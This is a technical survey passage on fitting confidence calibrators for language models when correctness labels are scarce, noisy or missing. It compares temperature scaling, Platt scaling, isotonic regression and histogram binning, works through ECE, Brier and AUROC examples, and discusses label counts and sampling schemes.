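# Fitting confidence calibrators when correctness labels are scarce, noisy or missing

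## Confidence, correctness labels and calibrators

Confidence calibration adjusts a model's confidence to match how often the model is right. It matters for large language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, because they produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Calibration usually starts with a confidence score, a number for each answer that is meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. A grader (a person or a program) then gives each answer in a set a correctness label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A small function, the calibrator, learns from these scores and labels to turn a score into a probability of correctness, without changing the model. It can then be used on ungraded answers.

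Correctness labels are the hardest part of the data to get. Grading free-text answers takes time and often expertise, graders make mistakes, and a new kind of question may have no labels at all. It is therefore important to know what a calibrator can learn from a few labels, from faulty ones or from substitutes.

### Where scores and labels come from

The confidence score that needs the least extra computation comes from token probabilities, which a model already computes as it writes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6.

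Stated (or "verbalized") confidence is a probability that the model writes next to its answer when the prompt asks for one. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that for chat models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated confidence is often better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. In smaller models it can be close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, under a minimal prompt, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

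In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) have the model propose an answer, then show it the question and answer together and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true".

Self-consistency is the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that agree with a given answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this sampling to raise accuracy by majority vote, and mentioned uncertainty estimates as another use.

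None of these numbers is a probability of correctness as it stands. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that on four-option questions the majority answer's share cannot fall much below 1/4 even if the model picks at random. Token scores change with the surrounding prompt. Kim and Kang scored identical answers from five open models on four datasets, first after the question alone and then in the prompt that had produced them. The mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and the answers' ranking by score also changed. A calibrator is therefore specific to one score measured in one way, and changing the prompt can invalidate it.

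Labelling answers as correct or incorrect also involves choices. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) uses only mathematics problems, where a program can extract the final number and compare it with the reference. Tian and colleagues used trivia and science questions, where exact matching rejects too many correct answers that are worded differently, so they had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 decide whether an answer was equivalent to the reference.

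### Calibration and three ways to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and document classifiers, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be correct. A finite sample can only approximate this condition, and the three common measures approximate it in different ways. The ten invented answers below are enough to compute all three by hand. Seven are correct, so the base rate (overall accuracy) is 0.7.

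| Answer | Confidence score | Correctness label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| D | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| E | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| F | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| G | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| H | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| I | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| J | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. With ten bins of equal width, the three score levels fall into three separate bins. Accuracy is 4/5 at 0.95, 2/2 at 0.85 and 1/3 at 0.75, so

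ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.417 = 0.23.

The result depends on the bins. With all ten answers in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.87 and the accuracy is 0.70, giving an ECE of 0.17, because the underconfident answers F and G now cancel part of the overconfidence in other answers. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. For one image classifier, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use bins with equal numbers of predictions.

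**The Brier score** is the mean of the last column, 2.145 / 10 = 0.2145. A lower score is better, and computing it requires no bins. Kumar and colleagues note that it is the sum of the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. In the example, the first term is 0.068. The second is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the score levels, 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.222 = 0.147. A calibrator can remove the first term but cannot reduce the second, which measures how mixed the correct and incorrect answers are at each score level.

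**AUROC** is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Seven correct answers and three incorrect ones (E, I and J) make 21 pairs. Four correct answers tie with E and three score lower, which gives 2 points. Six correct answers score higher than I and J and one ties with them, which gives 6.5 points for each. The total is 15 points, so AUROC is 15 / 21 = 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.71 but ruin the calibration.

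### The constant predictor

Suppose a predictor ignores the answers and assigns 0.7 to all ten. Every answer lands in one bin with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. In general, assigning the base rate p to every answer gives a Brier score of p(1 − p).

The constant thus beats the table's scores on ECE (0 against 0.23) and slightly on the Brier score (0.21 against 0.2145), though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Perfect calibration at their three levels would lower the Brier score of the table's scores to 0.147, whereas recalibration cannot improve the constant. Several papers mention such a case in passing. Tian and colleagues describe a system that guesses at random with 50% confidence in a footnote, and Kumar and colleagues describe a model that outputs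 0.5 for every picture in a half-dog, half-cat dataset.

Real confidence scores can be nearly constant. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct correctly answered 93.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The ECE of its answer-token score was 0.062, equal to the error rate to three decimals, as would be expected if the score were about 1 for nearly every answer. Isotonic regression, a calibrator described below, cut the ECE by 69%, to 0.019, but replacing every score with a constant near the base rate could have done the same. A drop in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a calibrated score is useful. It should be reported with AUROC or with a Brier score compared to p(1 − p), where p is the base rate.

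### Four calibrators

In the formulas below, z is the logit of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns a logit back into a probability.

| Calibrator | Calibrated probability | Free parameters | Ranking of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z / T), with T > 0 | 1 | Kept |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 | Kept if a > 0, reversed if a < 0 |
| Isotonic regression | The non-decreasing step function with the least squared error | Grows with the data | Never reversed, but ties appear |
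| Histogram binning | The observed accuracy in the score's bin | One per bin | Can change freely |

**Temperature scaling** with T above 1 moves probabilities toward 0.5. T = 2 changes the table's 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.81, 0.70 and 0.63. No temperature can take 0.75 below 0.5, even though only a third of the answers at that level were correct. The method works well when overconfidence is the only problem. Guo and colleagues, who proposed it for calibration, reduced the ECE of one 100-class image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting only T. Histogram binning reduced it to 2.7% and isotonic regression to 5.0%.

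Their version divides all of a model's logits, one per option, by T and then recomputes the options' probabilities. This doesn't change which option the model chooses, but it can change how answers rank across questions. For example, if one question has option probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and another has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, the top probabilities at T = 0.5 become 0.70 and 0.79, so the second answer now ranks above the first. The "kept" in the table applies to a single score with two outcomes, correct and incorrect.

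**Platt scaling** adds an intercept b, which can shift all probabilities up or down. It can also reproduce the constant predictor, with a = 0 and b = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Both scaling methods usually minimize the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and the fitted slope can be negative. Ma and colleagues obtained a slope of −0.30 for the P(True) score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SVAMP, an easy arithmetic set where the model was right 94% of the time. Their calibrator therefore assigns lower probabilities to higher raw scores.

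**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) describes the standard algorithm, pair-adjacent violators, which merges neighboring score levels when their accuracies are out of order. In the ten answers, accuracy is 1/3, 1 and 4/5 from the lowest score to the highest. The last two are out of order, so the algorithm pools them into 6/7, and the fitted function is 0.33 at 0.75 and 0.86 at the two higher levels. AUROC on these answers rises from 0.71 to 0.76. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) explains that AUROC does not fall because isotonic regression replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull.

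**Histogram binning** with the same three levels returns 1/3, 1 and 4/5 unchanged, so it ranks answers with confidence 0.85 above answers with confidence 0.95. The value of 1 for the middle level is based on two answers.

Preserving the ranking of answers can be a drawback when the original score ranks them badly. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, fitted a small neural network to a range of scores without requiring its output to rise with the score. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, the sequence probability of the model Qwen-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.33, meaning that it usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The fitted function raised the AUROC to 0.69, close to the 0.67 that reversing the order would give.

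A calibrator cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones if the score carries no information about correctness. Srey and colleagues prove that AUROC differs from 0.5 by at most √(I / (2p(1 − p))), where p is the base rate and I is the mutual information between score and correctness, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. At p = 0.7, a score with 0.01 nats of mutual information has an AUROC of at most about 0.65.

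### Few labels, wrong labels, no labels

Srey and colleagues identify the target of a calibrator that minimizes squared error or log-likelihood loss as P(correct | score), the share of correct answers among all answers with that score. As labels accumulate, a flexible calibrator approaches this relation, while one with only one or two parameters approaches the nearest curve it can represent. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) adds that if the score already orders answers perfectly by their true chance of being correct, isotonic regression recovers those chances. For any shortage of labels, the questions are therefore which relation between score and correctness the fitted function approaches, and how fast.

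When labels are scarce, a calibrator still estimates the right quantity but converges to it slowly. For example, if the true accuracy at score 0.85 were 0.7, two labeled answers at that score would both be correct 49% of the time, and histogram binning on those two answers would then estimate the accuracy as 100%. The number of labels needed depends on the calibrator and on the score.

When some labels are wrong, the calibrator estimates P(marked correct | score) rather than P(correct | score). If a grader accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the incorrect ones, answers with a true 0.5 probability of being correct are marked correct with probability 0.6, and more labels from the same grader only bring the fit closer to 0.6.

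Without labels, a calibrator has to be fitted to a substitute, such as agreement between samples, another model's confidence, or questions generated together with their answers. It then estimates the relation between the score and that substitute. This relation may be close to P(correct | score) or far from it, and there is no direct way to check without labels. Labels from a different set of questions are a borderline case. Even if they are all accurate, they may give the wrong relation for the questions of interest, since a score of 0.75 can go with 80% accuracy on trivia and 40% on hard arithmetic.

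## How many labeled answers a calibrator needs

A fitted calibrator can miss P(correct | score) because of bias or variance. Bias arises when the calibrator's family contains no curve close to the truth, as with temperature scaling and the answers scored 0.75 in the ten-answer example. Variance arises because a different fifty labels would have given a different curve. More labels reduce variance but not bias, and a calibrator with only one or two parameters needs fewer labels to keep variance low.

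Histogram binning has low bias but high variance. With enough narrow bins it can approximate almost any relation between score and correctness, but each bin's value is estimated from that bin's labels alone. If n labels fall in a bin with true accuracy p, the observed accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A hundred labels spread evenly over ten bins leave ten per bin. If a bin's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 0.14, so the observed accuracy can easily be 60% or 80%. Platt scaling has less variance because it uses all hundred labels to estimate only two parameters.

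### Fitting a curve first, binning it afterwards

Kumar and colleagues quantify this trade-off. They measure calibration error as a root mean square, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. To reach an error of ε, a scaling method such as Platt's needs on the order of 1/ε² labels, if some curve in its family has an error that low. Histogram binning with B bins needs on the order of B/ε² labels.

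The factor B follows from the standard error above. With n labels in B equally full bins, the expected squared error in each bin is p(1 − p)B/n. Setting this equal to ε² gives n = p(1 − p)B/ε². With ten bins and 70% accuracy, that is 840 labels for ε = 0.05 and 5,250 for ε = 0.02. By the same rough estimate, a two-parameter curve needs about a fifth as many.

Their own method, the scaling-binning calibrator, combines the two. It splits the calibration set into three parts:

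1. On the first part, fit a smooth curve g (a sigmoid, for example) from score to correctness by least squares.
2. On the second part, compute g for every answer and choose B bins so that each holds the same number of g values.
3. On the third part, average the g values in each bin. The calibrator then gives every new answer the average for its bin.

In step 3, histogram binning would average the labels instead of the g values. Labels are 0 or 1, while the g values within a bin are close together, so the average of the g values is far more stable. If the g values in one bin are spread evenly between 0.80 and 0.90, their standard deviation is 0.029, compared with 0.36 for labels with a mean of 0.85. Matching the precision of ten g values would take about 1,500 labels. The total number of labels needed falls to the order of 1/ε² + B. With B = 100 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, that is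 500 instead of 40,000.

Only the first step, fitting the curve, uses correctness labels. Kumar and colleagues split one labeled set in three, but the formulas for the second and third steps use only scores. A language model can generate ungraded answers with computation alone, so those answers can supply the scores for the later steps and all the labels can go into fitting the curve.

The theorem guarantees that with at least c(B log B + (log B)/ε²) labeled answers, the squared calibration error is, with high probability, at most twice the smallest squared error in the curve's family, plus ε². This guarantee is relative to the best curve in the family, so if no sigmoid fits well, the method will also fit poorly. The theorem also leaves the constant c unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate how many labels are needed.

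Kumar and colleagues compared scaling-binning with histogram binning on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they fitted both methods to 1,000 randomly drawn images and measured calibration error on all 10,000 validation images, repeating this 100 times. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error. In synthetic tests with a fixed number of labels, the squared error of histogram binning grew almost linearly with the number of bins, while the squared error of scaling-binning barely changed. Doubling the labels roughly halved the squared error of both methods.

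### Checking a calibrator takes labels of its own

Even a good smooth curve needs binning, because its calibration error cannot be checked otherwise. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any continuous calibrator and any choice of bins, there is a distribution of answers on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, because opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel within each bin. This cancellation cannot occur when a calibrator has only B possible outputs, so its error can be estimated from a finite sample.

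The usual estimate is still too high when the sample is small. For a perfectly calibrated predictor tested on 200 answers, with ten bins of 20 answers and 70% accuracy in each, sampling noise alone produces an expected squared gap of 0.21/20 = 0.0105, which corresponds to a calibration error of about 0.10. Kumar and colleagues correct for this with a method from meteorology that subtracts ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(n − 1) from each bin's squared gap, where ŷ is the bin's observed accuracy and n its number of answers. They prove that, with this correction, the number of labels needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows with √B instead of B, where B is the number of bins, which is a tenfold reduction for 100 bins.

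Simulation can show how large an ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) draw artificial correctness labels, using each answer's confidence as the probability that it is correct. For a group of 681 answers, the 95th percentile of the simulated ECE was 0.052. For a group of 25, it was 0.195, above that group's actual ECE of 0.154. Those 25 answers therefore gave no evidence of miscalibration, although their mean confidence was 12 points below their accuracy.

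Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that, without assuming a particular shape for the miscalibration, no estimator of ECE can beat an error on the order of (L·e/m)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Here m is the number of labels, e is the model's error rate, and L limits how steeply the gap between accuracy and confidence may change as confidence changes. Halving this minimum error takes eight times as many labels. With L = 1 and an error rate of 8%, the minimum for the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K is about 0.039.

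Wang calculates these floors by setting an unknown constant to 1, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Two calibrators tested on the same answers can also share much of their noise, which makes the difference between their errors easier to detect than either error alone. Even so, the floor is a reason to be wary of small differences. On GSM8K, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.015 after isotonic regression and 0.030 after temperature scaling for Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which answered 95.8% of the questions correctly. The floor for that error rate is 0.032, which is higher than both results.

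For accurate models, the uncertainty should be compared with the error rate. By the same formula, estimating a calibration error as small as e takes about L/e² labels. With L = 1, that is 400 labels for a model that errs 5% of the time and 10,000 for one that errs 1% of the time. Detecting a miscalibration of that size takes only on the order of 1/e labels, enough to contain about one error.

### Errors are scarcer than labels

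The same scarcity affects fitting. Suppose 50 labeled answers fall in a bin whose true accuracy is 95%. The expected number of errors is 2.5, but there is a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of seeing none, in which case histogram binning assigns the bin a probability of 1.

Temperature and Platt scaling work with logits (log-odds), so they depend on how precisely the log-odds are estimated. With n labels and accuracy p, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 50 labels, it is 0.65 at 95% accuracy and 0.28 at 50%. When errors are rare, np(1 − p) is nearly equal to the expected number of errors, so precision depends on how many errors the sample contains, and the many correct answers add very little.

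| True accuracy | Expected errors in 50 labels | Chance of no errors | Standard error of log-odds | Labels for a standard error of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | about 0 | 0.28 | 50 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.35 | 78 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% | 0.65 | 263 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 1.42 | 1,263 |

(The formula assumes a large sample, so the 1.42 in the last row is only nominal: most samples of 50 would contain no error at all.)

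If every answer has the same score of 0.99 and the true accuracy is 0.95, the right temperature is ln(0.99/0.01) / ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.56. Fitting the temperature to 50 labeled answers gives 1.18 if one is wrong and 2.09 if five are wrong. If none are wrong, the best fit has a temperature approaching zero, which pushes every probability towards 1. About 28% of samples of this size contain at most one error, and about 10% contain five or more.

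ECE hides much of this because it is computed from probabilities rather than log-odds. In probability terms, the standard error for 50 labels is smaller at 95% accuracy (0.03) than at 50% (0.07). But at 95% accuracy, one standard error either way in log-odds gives error rates from 2.7% to 9.2%, more than a threefold range. That range matters when the calibrated score is used to decide which answers a person should review.

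### What a learning curve shows

Khan and Misri measured how the error of four calibrators falls as labels are added. They used Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text with a list of options and returns a probability for each. They tested it on 1,065 synthetic items, such as support tickets, with labels from a language model. Laya was right on 69% of the items.

Its miscalibration differed by question type. On questions with twelve options, its mean confidence was 22 points above its accuracy, and on questions with three to five options it was 5 points below. A single temperature fitted on all the items raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.173 because the two groups needed opposite corrections. This error is bias in the sense above, so ten times as many labels would not have removed it. Khan and Misri therefore divided the items into four groups by question type and number of options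 and fitted a separate calibrator for each, which multiplies the number of labels needed.

They then capped the number of labels per group at values from 10 to 320, fitted the calibrators on at most four-fifths of the data, and measured ECE on the rest, averaging over the groups and eight random draws. The average ECE was 0.143 without calibration. Fitting a temperature reduced it to 0.089 with 10 labels per group, and only to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling became more accurate than the temperature at 40 labels per group and reached 0.046 at 320.

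| Calibrator | Labels per group to cut mean ECE by 35% | Mean ECE with all data | Rise in ECE from fitted to held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.078 | −0.001 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.074 | 0.108 |

The last column is a direct measure of variance. Isotonic regression had an ECE of zero on the answers used to fit it and 0.108 on the others, so its apparent perfection was noise. The temperature did equally well on both, but its error stopped falling early, as one would expect when bias dominates. (The third column averages ten ways of splitting the data and the fourth uses one, which is why isotonic regression looks better in the third.)

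With only one incorrect answer among the 25 in the smallest group, isotonic regression gave every answer there a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Platt scaling has a related weakness when a score threshold separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones, because the likelihood then keeps improving as the slope grows and no finite slope is best. In one nearly separable group, a standard fitting routine produced a slope of 79,820. Limiting the size of each fitting step fixed this and lowered the mean ECE from 0.139 to 0.078.

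Two features of the study's design limit how far these counts apply elsewhere. The groups had 681, 270, 89 and 25 answers, so only the largest could receive 320 labels, and the smallest stopped at about 20. More importantly, Khan and Misri fitted the temperature using the probability of every option and the identity of the right one. This gives more information than a correctness label, because when the model answers wrongly, the fit also uses the probability it gave the right option. A grader of free-text answers supplies only a 0 or 1, and ten such labels will not determine a temperature as well.

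### Why harder questions can need fewer labels

Ma and colleagues used labels that record only right or wrong for their mathematics problems. They fitted isotonic regression and temperature scaling to one score for Llama-3.1-8B, the mean probability of the answer's tokens, using random samples of increasing size from the calibration data. Fifty labels greatly reduced ECE on all three datasets. GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, needed fewer labels than GSM8K or SVAMP.

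They attribute this to the number of errors in the sample. The model was right on 82% of GSM8K and 83% of SVAMP but only 35% of GSMHard, so 50 randomly chosen labeled answers would include about 9 errors from each easier set and 32 from the hard one. A small sample from an easy set is mostly confident correct answers, which makes it hard to tell how overconfident the model is. They therefore suggest including more errors in the calibration set.

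The size of the initial gap probably matters as much, because a noisy estimate can easily reduce a large gap. Before calibration, the ECE was 0.622 on GSMHard and 0.166 on GSM8K. A crude calibrator that always outputs the accuracy measured on n labeled answers misses the true accuracy p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on average. It would need about 2 labels on GSMHard and 14 on GSM8K to halve the original ECE.

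With 50 labels, the constant's measured ECE would be roughly 0.04 on GSM8K and 0.06 on GSMHard, including noise from the test sets. Isotonic regression reached 0.056 and 0.064 with the full calibration sets of 7,473 and 919 answers. So the finding that 50 labels suffice may mean little more than that 50 labels are enough to estimate the base rate. Testing this would require AUROC or the Brier score at each sample size, but the published curve shows only ECE.

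The 0.056 on GSM8K is also too large to be explained by variance, given over 7,000 labels. The calibration answers came from the dataset's training questions, which may have been in the model's own training data, so its accuracy on them could differ from its accuracy on the test questions. More labels from the training questions would not correct that difference.

### A map that can reverse the ranking

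Srey and colleagues used as few as eight labels with a much more flexible calibrator, their neural network whose output need not rise with the score. Their method, Truth Anchoring, uses a network with three hidden layers of 32 units and over 2,000 parameters. The training loss combines the usual log-likelihood loss with a penalty for each pair in which an incorrect answer gets a higher output than a correct one. Training stops when AUROC on validation data stops improving.

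They tested it on three sets of factual questions. The few-label results are averages over ten confidence scores. These results all appear to be for Ministral-3-8B, since the figures for the full label set match that model's. The table shows the change in AUROC, in points out of 100.

| Labels | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −7.4 | −2.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +3.2 |
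| SciQ | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +4.7 | +4.9 | +5.5 |
| PopQA | −51.3 | −0.1 | −6.1 | −2.6 | +0.3 | +2.7 |

The 51-point drop on PopQA took the average AUROC of the ten scores from 77 to 26. Losing all the information in the scores would have given 50, and exactly reversing all ten rankings would have given 23. The networks must therefore have mapped higher confidence to a lower chance of being right for nearly every score.

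A calibrator fitted to eight labels can easily learn a falling curve, which assigns lower confidence to higher scores. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, with scores between 0.6 and 0.95, and the two correct ones have scores of 0.3 and 0.4. A falling curve separates them perfectly. It lowers both parts of the loss and would also do well on any validation answers taken from the same eight, but it puts most pairs of new answers in the wrong order. Such samples are more likely when one kind of label is rare, and on PopQA correct answers are the rare kind. One of the ten scores had an ECE of 75% there. If that reflects overconfidence, at most a quarter of the answers were right. At 25% accuracy, more than a third of samples of eight contain at most one correct answer.

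A calibrator whose output cannot decrease as the score rises does less damage when it fails. Given the same eight answers, isotonic regression pools them all and returns 2/8 for every score. AUROC falls to 50, a loss of 27 points here instead of 51, and the constant output makes the failure obvious. Temperature scaling of the score would leave the ranking unchanged.

Platt scaling lies in between, because its slope can be negative. Negative slopes seem to be uncommon. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports positive slopes for all 22 combinations of model and task it covers. But Ma and colleagues found a slope of −0.30 on SVAMP with a calibration set of 700 answers. At the model's test accuracy, only about 40 of those answers would have been errors. With few labels, it is prudent to require a slope of at least zero unless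 there is good reason to think the score ranks answers backwards.

The PopQA loss with eight labels is probably the result of one very unlucky draw. The loss was almost zero with 16 labels and 6 points with 32, and eight labels on SciQ even brought a small gain. Srey and colleagues repeated their main experiment with five random seeds, but only with the full label set. The eight-label loss therefore shows how badly a flexible map can do, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

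ECE improved throughout on TriviaQA and SciQ, so Srey and colleagues describe the method as workable with few labels. Eight labels lowered the average ECE from 27 to 15 points on TriviaQA and from 33 to 14 on SciQ. A constant confidence fitted to eight labels would be expected to score 13 or 14 wherever accuracy is between 30% and 70%. With 128 labels, the constant would score about 3, while the network still scored 11 on TriviaQA and 15 on SciQ. Variance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The pairwise penalty and the stopping rule both favor ranking over calibration, and Srey and colleagues found that the penalty made ECE unstable.

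### Estimators trained on graded answers

A confidence estimator that reads the question and the answer can add information about correctness, which a calibrator of a single score cannot do, but it has far more to learn.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) is the standard reference on how many labeled answers a calibrator needs. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to predict whether a given answer was correct, using graded answers to questions from 16 datasets. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's fixed weights. They varied the number of graded answers from 200 to about 20,000 and tested on an open-ended version of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

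Kapoor and colleagues found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough to train a calibrator that beat both a prompt asking the model whether its answer was true and a method based on sampling several answers. ECE and AUROC kept improving with more data, but the gains shrank after about 5,000 answers. These counts exclude the 2,000 graded answers they set aside to fit a temperature.

Regularization greatly improved calibration. Average ECE was 10.8% with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions and 29.9% without it, while AUROC hardly differed (71.6% and 70.2%). A design that needs less compute, a small network that takes the unmodified model's internal features as input, did well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on open-ended ones. The base models date from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so a thousand of their answers would contain fewer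 errors to learn from.

The graded answers need not come from the model whose confidence is being estimated. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, after this training, predicted the correctness of Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) also trains an estimator on other models' graded answers, using prompts that name the model that answered and a target of "yes" or "no" according to the grade. One version leaves the answer out of the prompt, so the estimator has to predict from the question whether the named model will get it right. An organization that has already graded thousands of answers from older models could reuse those grades, and might then need new ones mainly to fit and check a small calibrator on top of the estimator.

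### Matching the calibrator to the labels

The learning curve for Laya gives a starting point if we convert its label counts into errors, using Laya's overall error rate of 31%. The last column below shows how many labeled answers would include the same number of errors at 95% accuracy. These figures are extrapolated from one small dataset, so they are a rough guide.

| Calibrator | Labels per group for Laya | Errors among them | Labels needed at 95% accuracy |
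|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| Platt scaling | 20 to 40 | 6 to 12 | 120 to 240 |
| Histogram binning, at least ten labels per bin | 40 | 12 | 240 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 25 | 490 |

The counts for the temperature are probably too low when the labels record only right or wrong. When a model is usually wrong, as on PopQA, the relevant count is the number of correct answers. With fewer than about three answers of the rarer kind, whether correct or incorrect, the labels support fitting little beyond the base rate, so a constant or a temperature held close to 1 is safer. Flexible networks on a single score offer little advantage below a hundred labels. Fine-tuned estimators start to be worthwhile at around a thousand labels, and they are the only option in this range that can substantially improve a poor ranking.

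Some studies have more labels than their calibrator needs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a single temperature on 1,000 questions. A temperature's error levels off long before 1,000 questions, and the study could have used the same labels to fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression, or to run a separate check.

The number of labeled answers a calibrator needs depends on the model's accuracy, how far the raw score is from calibrated, how many groups need their own correction, and whether the result has to be verified. Verification often takes the most labels. If a model is right 95% of the time, 300 graded answers contain about 15 errors, which is enough for a reasonable Platt fit. But with ten equally full bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have a measured ECE of about 0.03 on those 300 answers, so they are too few to tell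 whether the true ECE is 0.02 or 0.04.

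## Choosing which answers to label

Wrong answers contribute most to the precision of a fit, so labeling a random sample is wasteful when the model is usually right. An alternative is to select answers using something known before grading, such as the confidence score, the topic of the question or a prediction of its difficulty. Answers can also be selected by the outcome itself, so that wrong answers are more likely than right ones to enter the calibration set.

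The choice of which answers to label is harmless if P(correct | score) is the same in the calibration set as in the whole pool. Random selection ensures this, apart from sampling noise. Selecting by score also keeps it the same, selecting by topic or difficulty does so only under a condition, and selecting by outcome does not.

### Choosing by score, topic or difficulty

Suppose a team labels every answer with a score below 0.95 but only a random tenth of those above. The labeled answers with a score of 0.97 are still a random sample of all answers with that score, so their accuracy can be used to estimate the accuracy of the whole group. The selection changes only the mix of scores, which doesn't affect histogram binning with narrow bins. It does affect Platt scaling if no sigmoid fits exactly, because the curve then fits best where the labels are densest. It also affects estimates of overall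 accuracy and ECE. Weighting each labeled answer by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects for the changed mix, so in this example each labeled answer above 0.95 counts ten times.

Choosing by topic is riskier, because answers with the same score may be more accurate in one topic than another. Suppose that among answers with a score of 0.8, trivia answers are right 90% of the time and legal answers 50%. If the pool at that score is 80% trivia and 20% law, its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, but a team that labels equal numbers from each topic will measure 70%. Weights of 1.6 for trivia and 0.4 for law (each topic's share of the pool divided by its share of the labels) bring the estimate back to 82%. Fitting a separate calibrator for each topic also works, but it needs more labels.

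Selecting answers by predicted difficulty can bias the labeled sample, as selecting by topic can. If a difficulty predictor can pick out the errors among equally confident answers, accuracy at a given score must vary with predicted difficulty. The predictors that find errors the score misses are therefore the ones that distort P(correct | score) when used to choose which answers to label, and those labels need weights.

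### Choosing by outcome

If a bin has 450 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, a calibration set that keeps all the wrong answers and a random fifth of the correct ones will have 90 correct and 50 wrong. Accuracy in the bin then appears to be 64% instead of 90%. The odds of being correct fall from 9 to 1.8, a factor of 5, which lowers the log-odds by ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

The shift is the same in every bin, whatever its accuracy. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive this from Bayes' rule. If a(1) is the chance of keeping a correct answer and a(0) the chance of keeping a wrong one, then

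log-odds in the selected set = log-odds in the pool + ln(a(1) / a(0)).

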